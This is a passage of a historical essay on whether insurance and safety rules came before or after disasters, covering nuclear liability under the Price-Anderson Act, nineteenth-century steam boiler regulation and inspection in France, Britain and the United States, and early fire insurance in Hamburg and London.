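Congress had an estimate of the worst case before it voted. In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sent Congress *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, a study by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory that is usually called WASH-740 after its document number. The study was based on a hypothetical reactor with 500 megawatts of heat output, about the size of those that companies were planning. The reactor was some thirty miles from a major city and had run for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of radioactive material.

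The Brookhaven group considered three hypothetical accidents. In the mildest, radioactive material would escape from the reactor core but stay inside the containment building. Probably nobody outside would be hurt, but there would be evacuation costs. In the second, the gases, the iodine and 1 percent of the strontium would reach the open air, and between 2 and 900 people would receive fatal doses, depending on the weather and the size of the particles. In the third and worst, half of all the radioactive material would escape. The estimates for this accident ranged from zero to 3,400 deaths, zero to 43,000 injuries, and $500,000 to $7 billion in property damage, mostly for contaminated land.

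The likelihood of such an accident was harder to estimate. Some of the experts they consulted refused to give a number. Others put the chance of a major release at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion per reactor per year, but the group itself said these figures had "no demonstrable basis in fact". By then, reactors had run for more than 100 reactor-years without an injury in regular operation, but that record was too short to confirm such low odds.

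The study also worked out the danger to an average American. With 100 reactors, the most pessimistic odds and about 3,000 deaths per accident, the expected toll is

100 × (1/100,000) × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year

Averaged over roughly 170 million people, each person's chance of being killed by a reactor accident is less than 1 in 50 million, compared with about 1 in 5,000 for being killed by a car. Such an average makes a rare catastrophe look small, and it has no bearing on whether anyone could pay for one.

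In the worst case, the pools' $60 million of cover in 1957 would have paid for less than 1 percent of the $7 billion in property damage, and the full $560 million would have paid for 8 percent. Neither percentage accounts for deaths or injuries. If the whole $560 million had gone to the 46,400 people killed or hurt, each would have received about $12,000.

The AEC told Congress that most of the accidents in the study would cost no more than a few hundred million dollars, which the pools and the guarantee could have paid in full. The Act was therefore a reasonable answer to a bad accident, but not to the worst one in the study.

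A 1965 update raised the estimate to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The Price-Anderson Act's $560 million liability limit would have covered about 3 percent of that damage. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (Johnson 1990) traces how the AEC kept the update from the public until 1973. In June 1965, while Congress was considering whether to extend the Act, the AEC told the Joint Committee only that damages might be "substantially more" than in the first study.

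The gap between coverage and potential damage has not closed. Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage from the Fukushima accident at more than $200 billion, and today's $16.3 billion in coverage would meet about 8 percent of that, the same share as in 1957. They consider an accident on that scale unlikely in the United States.

### Whether the insurance really came first

The sequence of events supports the view, but there had been nuclear accidents before 1957.

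| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1952 | Fuel melts in NRX, a Canadian research reactor, and floods its basement with radioactive water |
| 1954 | McCune asks Congress for a federal guarantee. Engineers in Idaho deliberately melt part of a small test reactor, BORAX-I |
| June 1955 | The insurance executives report to the AEC |
| November 1955 | Part of the core melts in EBR-I, an experimental reactor in Idaho |
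| Spring 1956 | Insurers found the liability pools |
| March 1957 | The pools sell their first policy |
| 2 September 1957 | The Price-Anderson Act becomes law |
| 10 October 1957 | Workers discover a fire in a reactor at Windscale, England |
| January 1961 | An accident at SL-1, a small government reactor in Idaho, kills three people |
| March 1979 | Part of the core melts at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania |

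None of the accidents before September 1957 harmed the public. The AEC's engineers melted BORAX-I on purpose, and at EBR-I they knew that the fuel might melt because their experiment raised the power while cutting the flow of coolant. When the chief scientist wanted to shut EBR-I down, the operator misunderstood and used the slow control rods instead of the fast ones. Part of the core melted within two seconds. This accident cannot have started the work on nuclear insurance, because the insurance executives had submitted their report five months earlier and an AEC lawyer had already drafted an insurance bill.

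The accident may have had more to do with the safety provisions. In 1956 the AEC let a group of companies begin building a much larger reactor of the same general type as EBR-I on Lake Erie, between Detroit and Toledo, although its own experts still had unanswered questions. The dispute that followed helps explain why Anderson wanted those experts' reports made public. In 1966 some of the fuel in the Lake Erie reactor melted too, harming no one outside the plant.

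The Windscale fire was far more serious. It burned in a reactor that made plutonium for British weapons and spread radioactive iodine over the countryside, and the government had to destroy milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. The fire came five weeks after the Price-Anderson Act. If it had come first, the Act would probably appear today on lists of laws that followed a disaster, even though its contents and the reasons for it would have been the same. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the first fatal accident at an American power reactor was at SL-1 in 1961.

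Hiroshima is harder to discount. Everyone involved knew that radiation could kill, and McClure recalled that the average person associated nuclear energy with the atom bomb. In March 1954, fallout from an American bomb test in the Pacific sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. These losses happened elsewhere and involved a related technology, but they surely made it easier to believe that a reactor could hurt people miles away.

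But they gave insurers no idea how often reactors would fail, and a reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb. The witnesses Mazuzan and Walker describe talked about the material that builds up in reactor fuel, the wind direction, and how much their companies could afford to lose. The case is therefore good evidence that people can insure a technology before it has had its own disaster, but weaker evidence that they will act on a danger when nothing like it has ever hurt anyone.

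Nuclear power also began under two conditions that few other technologies have had together. Because it grew out of a weapons programme, the government already controlled the fuel, held the data, and could refuse anyone permission to run a reactor. And the companies knew years in advance when they would first load fuel.

### Whom the Act protected

Holifield, who voted against the bill in committee in both 1956 and 1957, thought it would encourage companies to gamble with public safety. He argued that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover a reactor in full, the government should not either. He wanted the government to build the early reactors itself, at isolated sites. A lawyer for the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, said the industry needed the insurance only to cover its own carelessness.

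Shavell's point about firms that cannot lose as much as the harm they cause gives this argument some support, because under Price-Anderson a reactor company could lose almost nothing through claims from neighbours. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Reitze and Rowe, 1987) gives the law professors' version of the complaint, arguing that people who live near reactors carry an uninsured risk for the benefit of customers who may live far away.

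Reitze and Rowe also found that the cover had risen by 25 percent in thirty years, from $560 million to $700 million, while the cost of living had risen by 278 percent. Keeping pace would have taken about $2.1 billion. They regarded the retrospective premiums as an illusion of cover, because most of the money did not exist until the utilities paid it. Because a cancer may appear decades after an accident, its victims would struggle to prove the cause, and earlier claimants might already have used up the fund.

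Defenders reply that victims would not have been fully compensated without a capped fund either, because a utility that lost its main asset in an accident could go bankrupt, leaving them with whatever private insurance it had bought. This judgment-proof problem explains why groups such as the Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth told Congress in the 1980s that a much-revised Price-Anderson Act could be worth having. The argument is weaker for suppliers such as General Electric and Westinghouse, which could have paid large claims. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected in 1975 that the Act shielded them too.

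Defenders of the cap answer the worry about carelessness by pointing out that an owner still stands to lose the plant in an accident. Reitze and Rowe concede that this gives utilities a strong reason to be careful, but doubt that it works as well on the builders. When opponents of a planned reactor challenged the cap, the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1978, reasoning that independent regulators, not lawsuits, were supposed to keep reactors safe. That reasoning holds only if the regulators do their job well. Holifield changed sides and defended the Act as chairman of the Joint Committee in the 1960s, apparently because he thought the industry had behaved responsibly since 1957.

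Arceneaux and colleagues say that the Act has met its aims at "negligible cost to the public". This is true of the money spent, since no American accident has exhausted the private insurance. But a guarantee has value even if nobody claims on it. The federal Bureau of the Budget made this point in 1956, when it persuaded the AEC to include a fee for the guarantee in its bill.

The critics are right that the Act protected the industry more completely than the public. Companies owed nothing above the cap, and victims had to hope that Congress would help. For any accident below the cap, though, a reactor's neighbours were better off with the Act than they would have been suing a bankrupt utility. It is still disputed whether private companies would have built the reactors without the Act. If General Electric meant what it said about Dresden, the Act arranged compensation for accidents but also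 made them possible by allowing the reactors to be built.

### What Three Mile Island paid for and what it changed

The pools faced their first large test at Three Mile Island in 1979. They had adjusters ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. The adjusters handed out money for living expenses and asked for any unused money back, and people returned several thousand dollars. The pools also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

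The lawsuits took much longer, and the last case ended in 2003. The pools settled a class action for economic losses, but Johnson reports that two years later only about $2.3 million had reached the people who had suffered those losses, while the lawyers who arranged the settlement had received more than $2.5 million. Altogether the pools paid about $71 million, with $42 million going to compensation and $29 million to expenses.

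The private insurance available for claims in 1979 was $140 million according to the NRC and $160 million according to Arceneaux and colleagues. Claims from the accident used about half of either amount, so the other utilities owed no retrospective premiums and the government paid nothing under its guarantee. The arrangements of 1956 and 1957 worked as their founders intended, but the accident caused no detectable injuries.

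The insurance arranged before the Three Mile Island accident worked much less well for the plant itself than for its neighbours. Cleaning up the reactor took about 12 years and cost roughly $973 million, nearly 14 times what the pools paid for claims and lawsuits. The owner had only $300 million of property insurance. Planners in the 1950s had worried about the neighbours, and no rule required a utility to have enough money for its own clean-up. The NRC introduced such a rule after the accident, and each site must now carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor.

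Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the firms it insures, is now the only company that provides this cover. The utilities set it up in 1980, at first to help pay for replacement electricity when an accident shut a plant. The industry founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, nine months after the accident. INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many from other utilities, to grade how well managers run each plant.

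The insurance pools were already inspecting reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. Under the property policy, an inspector who found a dangerous machine could suspend the insurance on it at once if the owner refused to shut it down. But the inspectors looked mainly at equipment, and the accident was caused largely by operators who misread what the equipment was doing. A utility also had little reason to care how other utilities trained their staff until an accident at one plant brought them all stricter rules and the threat of retrospective premiums. NEIL now insures only members of INPO, and a poor grade from INPO can raise a plant's premium.

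## Whose losses count: steam boilers in France, Britain and the United States

British insurers were combining boiler insurance with inspection by the 1860s, after half a century of explosions and long before the nuclear industry did the same. France had begun testing and inspecting boilers in the 1820s, when it had very few of them. France, Britain and the United States used much the same machine but regulated it at very different times, so boilers are a good test of whether a country needs losses of its own before it acts.

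A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam. Eighteenth-century British boilers seldom worked at more than 10 pounds per square inch, and explosions were rare. Then Richard Trevithick and other engineers raised the pressure above 30 pounds, which saved coal. The water in a high-pressure boiler is far above its ordinary boiling point, so if the metal splits, some of the water turns to steam at once and throws the wreckage outwards. Fitch reported in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an American paper from about 1916, that some exploded boilers had travelled half a mile or more.

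### What France required

In 1823 France had about 200 steam engines. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, writes that boilers had not yet caused an accident there. But the interior minister had heard of explosions in England and the United States and decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes, which in effect meant banning them from cities. Industrialists and engineers protested. High-pressure engines burned less coal, and before the railways a factory had to be close to its customers because road transport was so expensive. The government turned to the Academy of Sciences, and a commission that included the physicist André-Marie Ampère and the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed safety devices, which replaced the ban.

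The king signed the rules on 29 October 1823. They covered every engine working at more than two atmospheres, or twice the ordinary pressure of the air. Annales des Mines' *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression* contains the text, whose main requirements were these:

- The owner needed a permit and had to declare the engine's working pressure.
- Every boiler had to pass a test with a hydraulic press at five times that pressure. A state engineer then stamped it with the pressure it was built for.
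- The boiler needed two safety valves, either of which could release all the surplus steam. The stoker could reach one of them. The other sat under a locked grille, and the owner kept the key.
- It also needed two fusible plates, discs of soft alloy set into the top. One would melt at 10°C above the temperature that went with the stamped pressure, the other at 20°C above it.
- The boiler room had to be at least 27 times the size of the boiler, with light windows that opened outwards and a wall a metre thick between it and the neighbours. Nobody could live or work above it.
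- A state engineer had to visit at least once a year and press the owner to replace a worn boiler. The authorities could close the works of an owner who broke the rules.

The fusible plates worked because steam in contact with boiling water gets hotter as its pressure rises, so a plate that melts at a known temperature also opens at a known pressure. A boiler stamped for five atmospheres holds steam at about 152°C. Its plates would have melted at about 162°C and 172°C, which correspond to roughly 6.5 and 8 atmospheres, far below the 25 it had withstood in the test. A stoker who wanted more power could hang extra weights on the valve within reach, but could do nothing about the locked valve or the plates. The commission assumed that workers caused most accidents. Official instructions posted in the workshop covered everyday care, including putting potatoes in the water to keep scale from hardening.

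The instructions for the pressure test and the discs had to wait for experiments and the Academy's help, according to Annales des Mines' *Circulaire du 19 mai 1825 à MM. les Préfets des départemens*. Effective enforcement is therefore unlikely to have begun before 1825, two years after the founding.

France thus had a safety regime before it had a boiler accident, but the minister acted on losses elsewhere. The case disproves the claim that a country must have a disaster of its own before it regulates, though not the weaker claim that a disaster must happen somewhere first. Parisians also knew how destructive an industrial explosion could be, since a gunpowder factory in their city had blown up in 1794 and killed hundreds of people.

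### The thickness formula

In April 1828 the government also fixed how thick a boiler's metal had to be. Fressoz (2014), in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820*, believes that this was the first time an equation had defined the legal shape of a technical object:

t = 0.018 d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness, d the diameter, and n the highest working pressure in atmospheres. The formula uses n − 1 because the air outside pushes back with one atmosphere.

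The units need checking, because a wrong guess gives absurd results. Take a boiler one metre across that works at five atmospheres. With the diameter in metres, the thickness comes to 3.07 and the pressure hardly matters. With the diameter in millimetres, it comes to 75, and nobody built factory boilers from iron plate 75 millimetres thick. With the diameter in centimetres and the thickness in millimetres, the result is sensible:

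0.018 × 100 × (5 − 1) + 3 = 10.2 millimetres

A simple calculation confirms the roughly tenfold safety margin that Fressoz reports. Steam pressure tends to split a cylinder lengthwise into two halves. On each centimetre of this boiler's length, the force is about 1.03 × 4 × 100 = 412 kilograms. Leaving out the final 3 millimetres, the formula provides 7.2 millimetres of metal on each side to resist that force, or 1.44 square centimetres in all, so each square centimetre carries about 286 kilograms. Wrought iron broke at roughly 3,000, so the boiler could stand about ten times its working pressure. The margin is the same for any boiler, because a larger diameter or a higher pressure raises the load and the required thickness in the same proportion. The extra 3 millimetres presumably allowed for rust and wear, since officials wanted boilers that could still pass the test after long use.

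Under this rule, a boiler two metres across working at five atmospheres needed plate 17.4 millimetres thick, while a tube ten centimetres across needed only 3.7 millimetres. Fressoz thinks the rule helped to bring about the water-tube boiler, which heats water inside many narrow tubes and so needs no large shell around a fire. Julien Belleville developed it in France after 1850. He advertised his boilers as explosion-proof, and in the 1890s the Royal Navy put them in its cruisers.

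French industrialists complained that the rule held them back. At a government inquiry in 1860, boiler makers said their British rivals could sell for 30 to 40 percent less, but they attributed this to cheaper materials and larger workshops and did not mention the rules. The government still abolished the thickness requirement in 1865.

### Rules that let the plant stay

In both works, Fressoz argues that the French rules also made dangerous plant legitimate, so he does not regard them simply as a success for foresight. The best example is a gasholder, a tank for storing lighting gas, that the engineer Antoine Pauwels built near the Paris boulevards in 1822 and 1823. It was ten times the size of any in London, and a British engineer told the House of Commons that it must be "virtually ungovernable".

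Wealthy neighbours campaigned against the plant, led by Baron Walckenaer, a senior official and scholar. Walckenaer conceded that an explosion was unlikely but argued that its consequences would be so bad that Paris could accept no uncertainty. Gasholders had not yet caused an accident in France, so his was a fairly modern argument from foresight. It might have prevailed if the previous government had not already authorised the plant, because removing it would now have meant paying its owners heavy compensation. The government instead required rods to guide the gasholder as it rose and fell, monitoring devices, and materials that would not burn. Because these rules were national, they established a right to have gasholders in cities all over France.

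Fressoz adds that the rules affected who was blamed. If the state had certified a machine as safe, an accident seemed to be the worker's fault. French mining engineers often reached that conclusion in their accident reports, and it also spared them from explaining why their inspections had missed a bad boiler.

The claim fits gasholders better than boilers. The French rules on the room and the wall did restrict where boilers could go, and Britain had nothing like them. A witness told a parliamentary committee in 1870 that British boilers stood under pavements, in hotel kitchens and in factory basements, and that anyone could put one almost anywhere. In 1866 a civil engineer whom the British government had sent to a collapsed mill advised against placing boilers in the main block of a building, 43 years after France had required a separate room. But the minister's original ban would have kept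 high-pressure boilers out of French cities entirely, so the scientists' rules were more permissive.

French gasworks also seem to have been safer than British ones, though the British industry started twenty years earlier. One factory in Whitechapel, London, stored gas in huge sacks, another used old beer barrels, and a Manchester businessman floated his gasholders in a pond. London had no board to oversee gas safety and quality until 1872, seven years after a gasholder explosion in the city killed 12 people.

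### Why Britain did not follow

Britain had more reason to act than France. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, traces the first official inquiry to an explosion in London in 1815, when a cast-iron boiler failed because one side was too thin. In 1817 a House of Commons committee asked for wrought-iron boilers on steamboats, with two safety valves, testing and inspection, but Parliament adopted none of these measures. Fressoz writes that the government rejected a bill, while Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, says the proposal lapsed because the state had no engineers to do the inspections.

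Fressoz explains the difference between the countries mainly by how much equipment each already had. By 1817 Britain already had thousands of boilers and several dozen gasworks. Applying a new standard to all of them would have meant rebuilding or scrapping much of the country's plant. Exempting the old boilers would have given their owners an advantage over anyone who bought a new one. France had hardly any such machines when it wrote its rules, so it did not face this choice.

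This argument is convincing for factories but weaker for steamboats, the subject of the 1817 committee. Steamboats had been in commercial service in Britain for only five years, so a rule would have upset few owners. Bartrip's explanation fits steamboats better. France had a corps of state mining engineers around the country who could test and stamp boilers, and Britain did not. The French government also had more faith in mathematicians, and it had abolished the guilds that used to police workmanship, which left a gap for the state to fill. British witnesses trusted practical engineers more than scientists. They said that rules would be out of date as soon as they were made, and that owners had every reason to prevent explosions in their own factories.

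Recorded explosions in Britain rose from 13 in the 1820s to 104 in the 1840s and 483 in the 1860s, when they killed 710 people. Better records and a growing number of engines explain part of the increase. Between 1863 and 1868, boilers killed 390 people, compared with 244 passengers killed on the railways, yet Parliament passed no law on factory boilers. Bartrip cites this as evidence against the historian Oliver MacDonagh's view that Victorian governments intervened once conditions became intolerable. Defending that view by saying boiler deaths were not yet intolerable risks making it true by definition.

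### Inspection sold with insurance

Manufacturers founded the British regime themselves. The engineer William Fairbairn testified at many inquests into explosions, and from 1851 he called for an association to inspect boilers regularly. In 1854 an explosion at Rochdale killed ten people, and the coroner's jury also asked for frequent inspection. By then Fairbairn and a group of Manchester mill owners were already meeting. In January 1855 they formally established what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, with 271 members.

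The founders wanted to prevent explosions, but also to keep the government out of their factories. Fairbairn wrote in an 1863 letter, which appears in a biography of him on Electric Scotland, that the public had become so alarmed that the founders had to act "in order to prevent Government interference". Bartrip thinks they exaggerated the threat, because officials showed little interest in regulating boilers in the 1850s. In any case, the losses influenced manufacturers indirectly, by making them afraid of what Parliament might do about the explosions, whereas aircraft makers in the 1920s asked Congress for rules.

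The association charged an entrance fee and 30 shillings a year for each boiler, and its engineers visited regularly and wrote reports. They could give advice but had no power to stop anyone. The association refused to insure boilers because Fairbairn feared moral hazard. The committee said insurance would encourage "a carelessness which the committee think should be punished rather than rewarded".

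Some owners did not join the association because it lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected exploded. In 1859 its former chief engineer helped to found the first company to insure boilers against explosion. In 1864 the association gave in and offered a guarantee, later £300 a boiler, which was effectively insurance. By 1865 the company covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association had fewer than 2,000.

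The new company dealt with moral hazard by spending most of the premium on prevention. For each boiler it charged 17 shillings a year for inspection and 3 shillings for insurance, so 10,000 boilers would bring in £8,500 for inspection and £1,500 for claims. The average British rate in the 1860s was about six explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers. If each explosion cost £300, claims at that rate would come to £1,800 and the company would lose money on the insurance. The rate for boilers that the insurers inspected was about two, which would reduce claims to £600. The insurer therefore had a financial reason to inspect well, which Fairbairn's original association had lacked.

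Fressoz concludes that the British insurers inspected better than the French state. They visited five times a year, and on one visit an engineer examined the inside of the boiler. French mining engineers came once a year, looked only at the outside, and mainly checked that the required valves and discs were in place. The insurers' engineers followed the progress of corrosion and proposed repairs. Insurers also charged more for older boilers, because they saw wear as the main danger. According to a French manual of 1830, the mining engineers knew little about boilers, and owners who obeyed the rules gained legal protection even though most accidents came from poor maintenance.

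Marten's list of 1,046 explosions suggests that neither approach would have been enough on its own, since thick plates would have prevented some explosions and regular visits others. Marten, who worked for an insurer, could name a cause for 649. Worn or corroded metal caused 145, and excess pressure or other carelessness 137. Faulty construction or neglected repairs caused 125, and collapsing internal tubes, generally too weak from the start, 119. Most of the remainder came from low water, which let the fire overheat the metal.

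In the 1860s France, which had state rules, and Britain, which did not, both had about six explosions a year per 10,000 boilers. Boilers under insurance inspection had about two. A witness in 1870 estimated that fewer than a fifth of British boilers were under independent inspection. If so, the rest had about seven. Another witness that year said that the firms which paid for inspection were the ones that already looked after their plant. Part of the gap between two and seven therefore reflects better owners, though nobody has measured how much.

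Grace's Guide's *Manchester Steam Users Association* reports that only one of the 44 explosions the association recorded in 1896 involved a member's boiler. This proves very little about whether its inspections prevented explosions. The association had 2,689 boilers under inspection in 1874, when Britain had perhaps 100,000. If its share was about the same in 1896, it had between 2 and 3 percent of the boilers and 2 percent of the explosions.

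Bartrip is more sceptical of private inspection than Fressoz. An insurer could only refuse to renew a policy, and some owners kept using boilers that insurers had turned down, sometimes with disastrous results. Others refused to stop work for an internal inspection. Many bought a token policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and with so little at stake the company did not always make one. Explosions and deaths fell from the 1870s, but they might have fallen anyway, because makers had begun to use mild steel instead of wrought iron and to rivet by machine. The insurers probably deserve some of the credit, since the boilers they inspected already had a better safety record in the 1860s, but they could not help people who lived or worked beside a boiler whose owner did not want it inspected.

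Private inspection also delayed public inspection. In 1869 an MP introduced a bill for the government to inspect every boiler. The private inspection bodies lobbied against it, and he withdrew it without a debate. After he tried again in 1870, Parliament appointed a committee whose chairman also sat on the Manchester association's committee. The parliamentary committee rejected compulsory inspection because it thought owners would feel less responsible. By 1875 even the association was frustrated with owners who kept using dangerous boilers, and it asked the government for an official inquiry into every explosion. Parliament provided for these inquiries in 1882, soon after an explosion at Batley killed 16 people. Technical rules for factory boilers followed only in 1902, 79 years after the French ones.

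### American steamboats

The first American rules covered steamboats, which carried thousands of people on the western rivers. After the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour in 1824, killing 13, a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers failed. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other states copied it, but according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* their laws were almost useless, because they applied only to travel within each state. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing about 60. Congress again passed no rules, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study the problem. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved some popular theories, including the idea that water inside a boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen.

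The Senate passed a steamboat safety bill early in 1838. That April the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and the House then passed the legislation too. As with the oil spill law of 1990, the disaster helped an existing bill pass. The law was weak. Inspectors' only income from the job was the $5 that boat owners paid them per visit, and the law did not explain what inspectors should look for. It made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners were judgment-proof.

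A second law, in 1852, set up a federal inspection service whose officers tested boilers every year at one and a half times the working pressure. They could order changes and license engineers. Some western boat owners supported the law because the government would now pay for the inspections.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, tested whether either law worked. They estimated explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew in every year from 1825 to 1860 and looked for a drop after each law, allowing for the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and the number of people on each boat. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. After the 1852 law, explosions were about 65 percent lower than the other factors would predict. They also used the trend up to 1851 to predict the number of explosions without the 1852 law. The prediction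 was about 22 for 1853, when there were five, and about ten for 1860, when there were six.

Steamboats had been getting safer long before the 1852 law, with explosions per mile falling by more than 90% between 1825 and 1851 as builders made many small improvements. One was a separate pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, when most explosions happened. It came into wide use just before 1852, so some of the drop credited to the law may be due to the pump. When Langlois and colleagues tested false dates for the law, they found no similar drop for 1848 or 1850 and a weaker one for 1854 and 1856, which supports the real date. Many explosions had given Congress a reason to act, but losses per mile were already falling when it did.

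Even the stronger American rules were much looser than the French ones. The 1852 law allowed a typical western boiler, 42 inches across and made of iron a quarter of an inch (about 6.4 millimetres) thick, to run at up to 110 pounds per square inch. At that pressure, the French formula would have required iron about 17 millimetres thick.

### Hartford and Brockton

Nobody inspected most American factory boilers. In 1857 some young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, formed the Polytechnic Club to discuss science in everyday life, where they often talked about boiler explosions. They came to favour selling inspection and insurance together, so that the insurance would encourage owners to accept inspection and guarantee that it was done well. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than 1,800 people. In June 1866 members of the club founded the Hartford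 Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now called HSB.

The club was already eight years old when the *Sultana* exploded, although the dates alone make the company look like a response to the disaster. British insurers had been selling the same combination of inspection and insurance since 1859, so HSB is wrong to call it "a totally new concept". New England's fire insurers were also already inspecting the mills they covered. The company was not founded to cover risks like the *Sultana*, because federal inspectors had been responsible for passenger steamboats since 1852. The disaster may have helped the company find investors and customers, but HSB's own history presents it as one of many explosions.

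Hartford had almost no loss history of its own. Fitch reports that the founders set their first rates mostly by judgement and partly from the English companies' limited experience. They charged 1 percent of the sum insured at 80 pounds of pressure and up to 1.5 percent at higher pressures, with a minimum of $30 a year. Hartford spent about half of its premiums on inspection, a smaller share than in Britain but still its largest expense. In the ten years to 1915, its inspectors reported nearly 1.7 million defects and classed about one in ten as dangerous.

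In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the explosion and fire killed 58 people. Massachusetts issued legal rules for boilers two years later, and in 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code for building them. Brockton is usually treated as the reason, and it clearly moved the state, but it was far from the first warning. In 1880 alone, 170 American boilers exploded and killed 259 people, according to figures from Hartford Steam Boiler (HSB) in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. In 1894 thirty-six boilers blew up together at Shamokin, Pennsylvania, and no national code followed. HSB says its own specifications were the standard for makers long before the 1914 code, so the engineers who wrote the code did not have to start from nothing.

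### Explosions per 10,000 boilers

Fressoz compares the countries in the years from 1882 to 1892. The rates are per 10,000 boilers a year.

| Country | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

By then the British and French systems had become more alike. France had stopped requiring yearly visits by state engineers in 1865. From 1880 it required a yearly inspection inside and out but did not specify who should do it, and owners' associations on the Manchester model did some of the work. The two countries had the same explosion rate, although British explosions killed half as many people. The difference in deaths may come partly from counting. After 1882 British owners had to report every explosion, including small ones that hurt nobody, which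 would lower the average number of deaths per explosion. The number of British boilers is only an insurers' estimate.

The American figures are too high for such errors to explain. Fressoz infers that Hartford failed to win enough customers or to reduce the risk as British insurers did. Hartford's account instead gives the impression of a company that set the country's standards from the start. The company has an interest in its reputation and gives no figures for explosions among the boilers it insured. But a national rate cannot settle the question either, because it combines Hartford's boilers with the many that nobody inspected.

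Fressoz also blames the scattered sawmills, with their cheap machinery and little supervision. The records support him, since 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880 were in sawmills and other woodworking mills. Fitch says such mills looked after their boilers badly, and that inspecting a few small boilers in remote places cost more per boiler. Hartford probably found these mills the hardest customers to reach. It may well have made the boilers it insured safer, as the British companies seem to have done, without making much difference nationally. Its inspectors, unlike the French engineers of 1823, could visit only the owners who chose to pay.

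## Whether disaster created the institution or released a plan: fire insurance

Fire insurance, which was already nearly two centuries old when British companies began insuring boilers, is the case people most often cite to show that a disaster has to come first. In September 1666 the Great Fire of London destroyed about 13,000 houses, and their owners had no insurance. Read (2016), writing for the London Museum, gives the usual account, in which the destruction of a city makes people think about safety and repairs, and so a builder named Nicholas Barbon set up the first insurance company in 1680. This account doesn't explain the fourteen-year delay, and it leaves out people who had agreed or proposed to share fire losses before 1666.

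### Fire contracts before the Great Fire

In 1591 the owners of 101 breweries in Hamburg signed a contract to help one another after fires. Each promised 10 Reichstaler, a large silver coin, to any member whose building burned, so a victim could count on 1,000 from the other hundred. *Seit 1676 Hamburgs Gebäudeversicherer* (Poppelbaum 2009), the city fire insurer's own history, describes the terms. The victim had to spend the money on rebuilding within a year and a day. Sworn carpenters and masons valued partial damage, and anyone who bought a member's building took over its obligations. Other owners copied the idea, usually in groups of about a hundred.

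These groups could cope with the loss of one brewery but not of a whole street. If a fire destroyed ten members' buildings, each of the other 91 owed 100 Reichstaler. Between 1672 and 1676 five large fires destroyed 118 houses in and around Hamburg, along with warehouses and whale-oil works, and members of overstretched groups asked the city council for help. In September 1676 the council proposed merging the contracts into one city fund. The citizens' assembly agreed on 30 November, and the fund opened the following February with about 4,000 buildings, insured for 24 million marks.

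Poppelbaum writes that the London fire had worried people in Hamburg too, but attributes the city's resolve mainly to its own fires of April and June 1676, and says it could act quickly because contracts were already in place. An insurer has reason to stress its age, but Scott (1912), in *The Constitution and Finance of English, Scottish and Irish Joint-Stock Companies*, also dates Hamburg's system to 1591. According to Risk & Insurance's *Move Over, Uncle Sam. The World’s Oldest Insurer Turned 350 This Year*, farmers in neighbouring Schleswig-Holstein had been running fire guilds for 150 years by 1676. Mill owners north of Amsterdam were signing mutual fire contracts by 1663. Routine losses seem to have been enough to produce all of these arrangements.

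Before the Great Fire of 1666, England had proposals for fire insurance but no contracts. Medieval guilds had covered their members' fire losses, and Scott thinks their decline left nobody to organise such cover. Scott records insurance schemes in 1635 and 1638. Clow (2020) describes the second in *The Design of Trust, Past and Present*, a thesis on how English fire insurers won customers' confidence. Two men asked Charles I for a patent to insure houses across London, with a security fund in the City's treasury. They argued that "many times a poor man's house is burnt, being all his livelihood". They may have been thinking of the 1633 fire that destroyed about 40 houses on London Bridge, but their argument concerned ordinary house fires. The king agreed on condition that nobody had to join. The petitioners therefore had political permission 28 years before the Great Fire, but the record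 ends there, and it is unknown whether they lacked customers or money.

### Why London took fifteen years

In 1667, the year after the Great Fire, Parliament required new houses in the City to have outer walls of brick or stone. Kings had been ordering Londoners to build in brick since the start of the century, with little effect. Gresham College's *Protecting London* describes a long history of such efforts, in which enthusiasm soon faded after each fire and builders often disregarded the rules. The 1666 fire destroyed the timber houses, so a rule about new buildings covered nearly all of the burned area. Fressoz similarly explains the early French boiler rules by the fact that France had few existing boilers whose owners might object.

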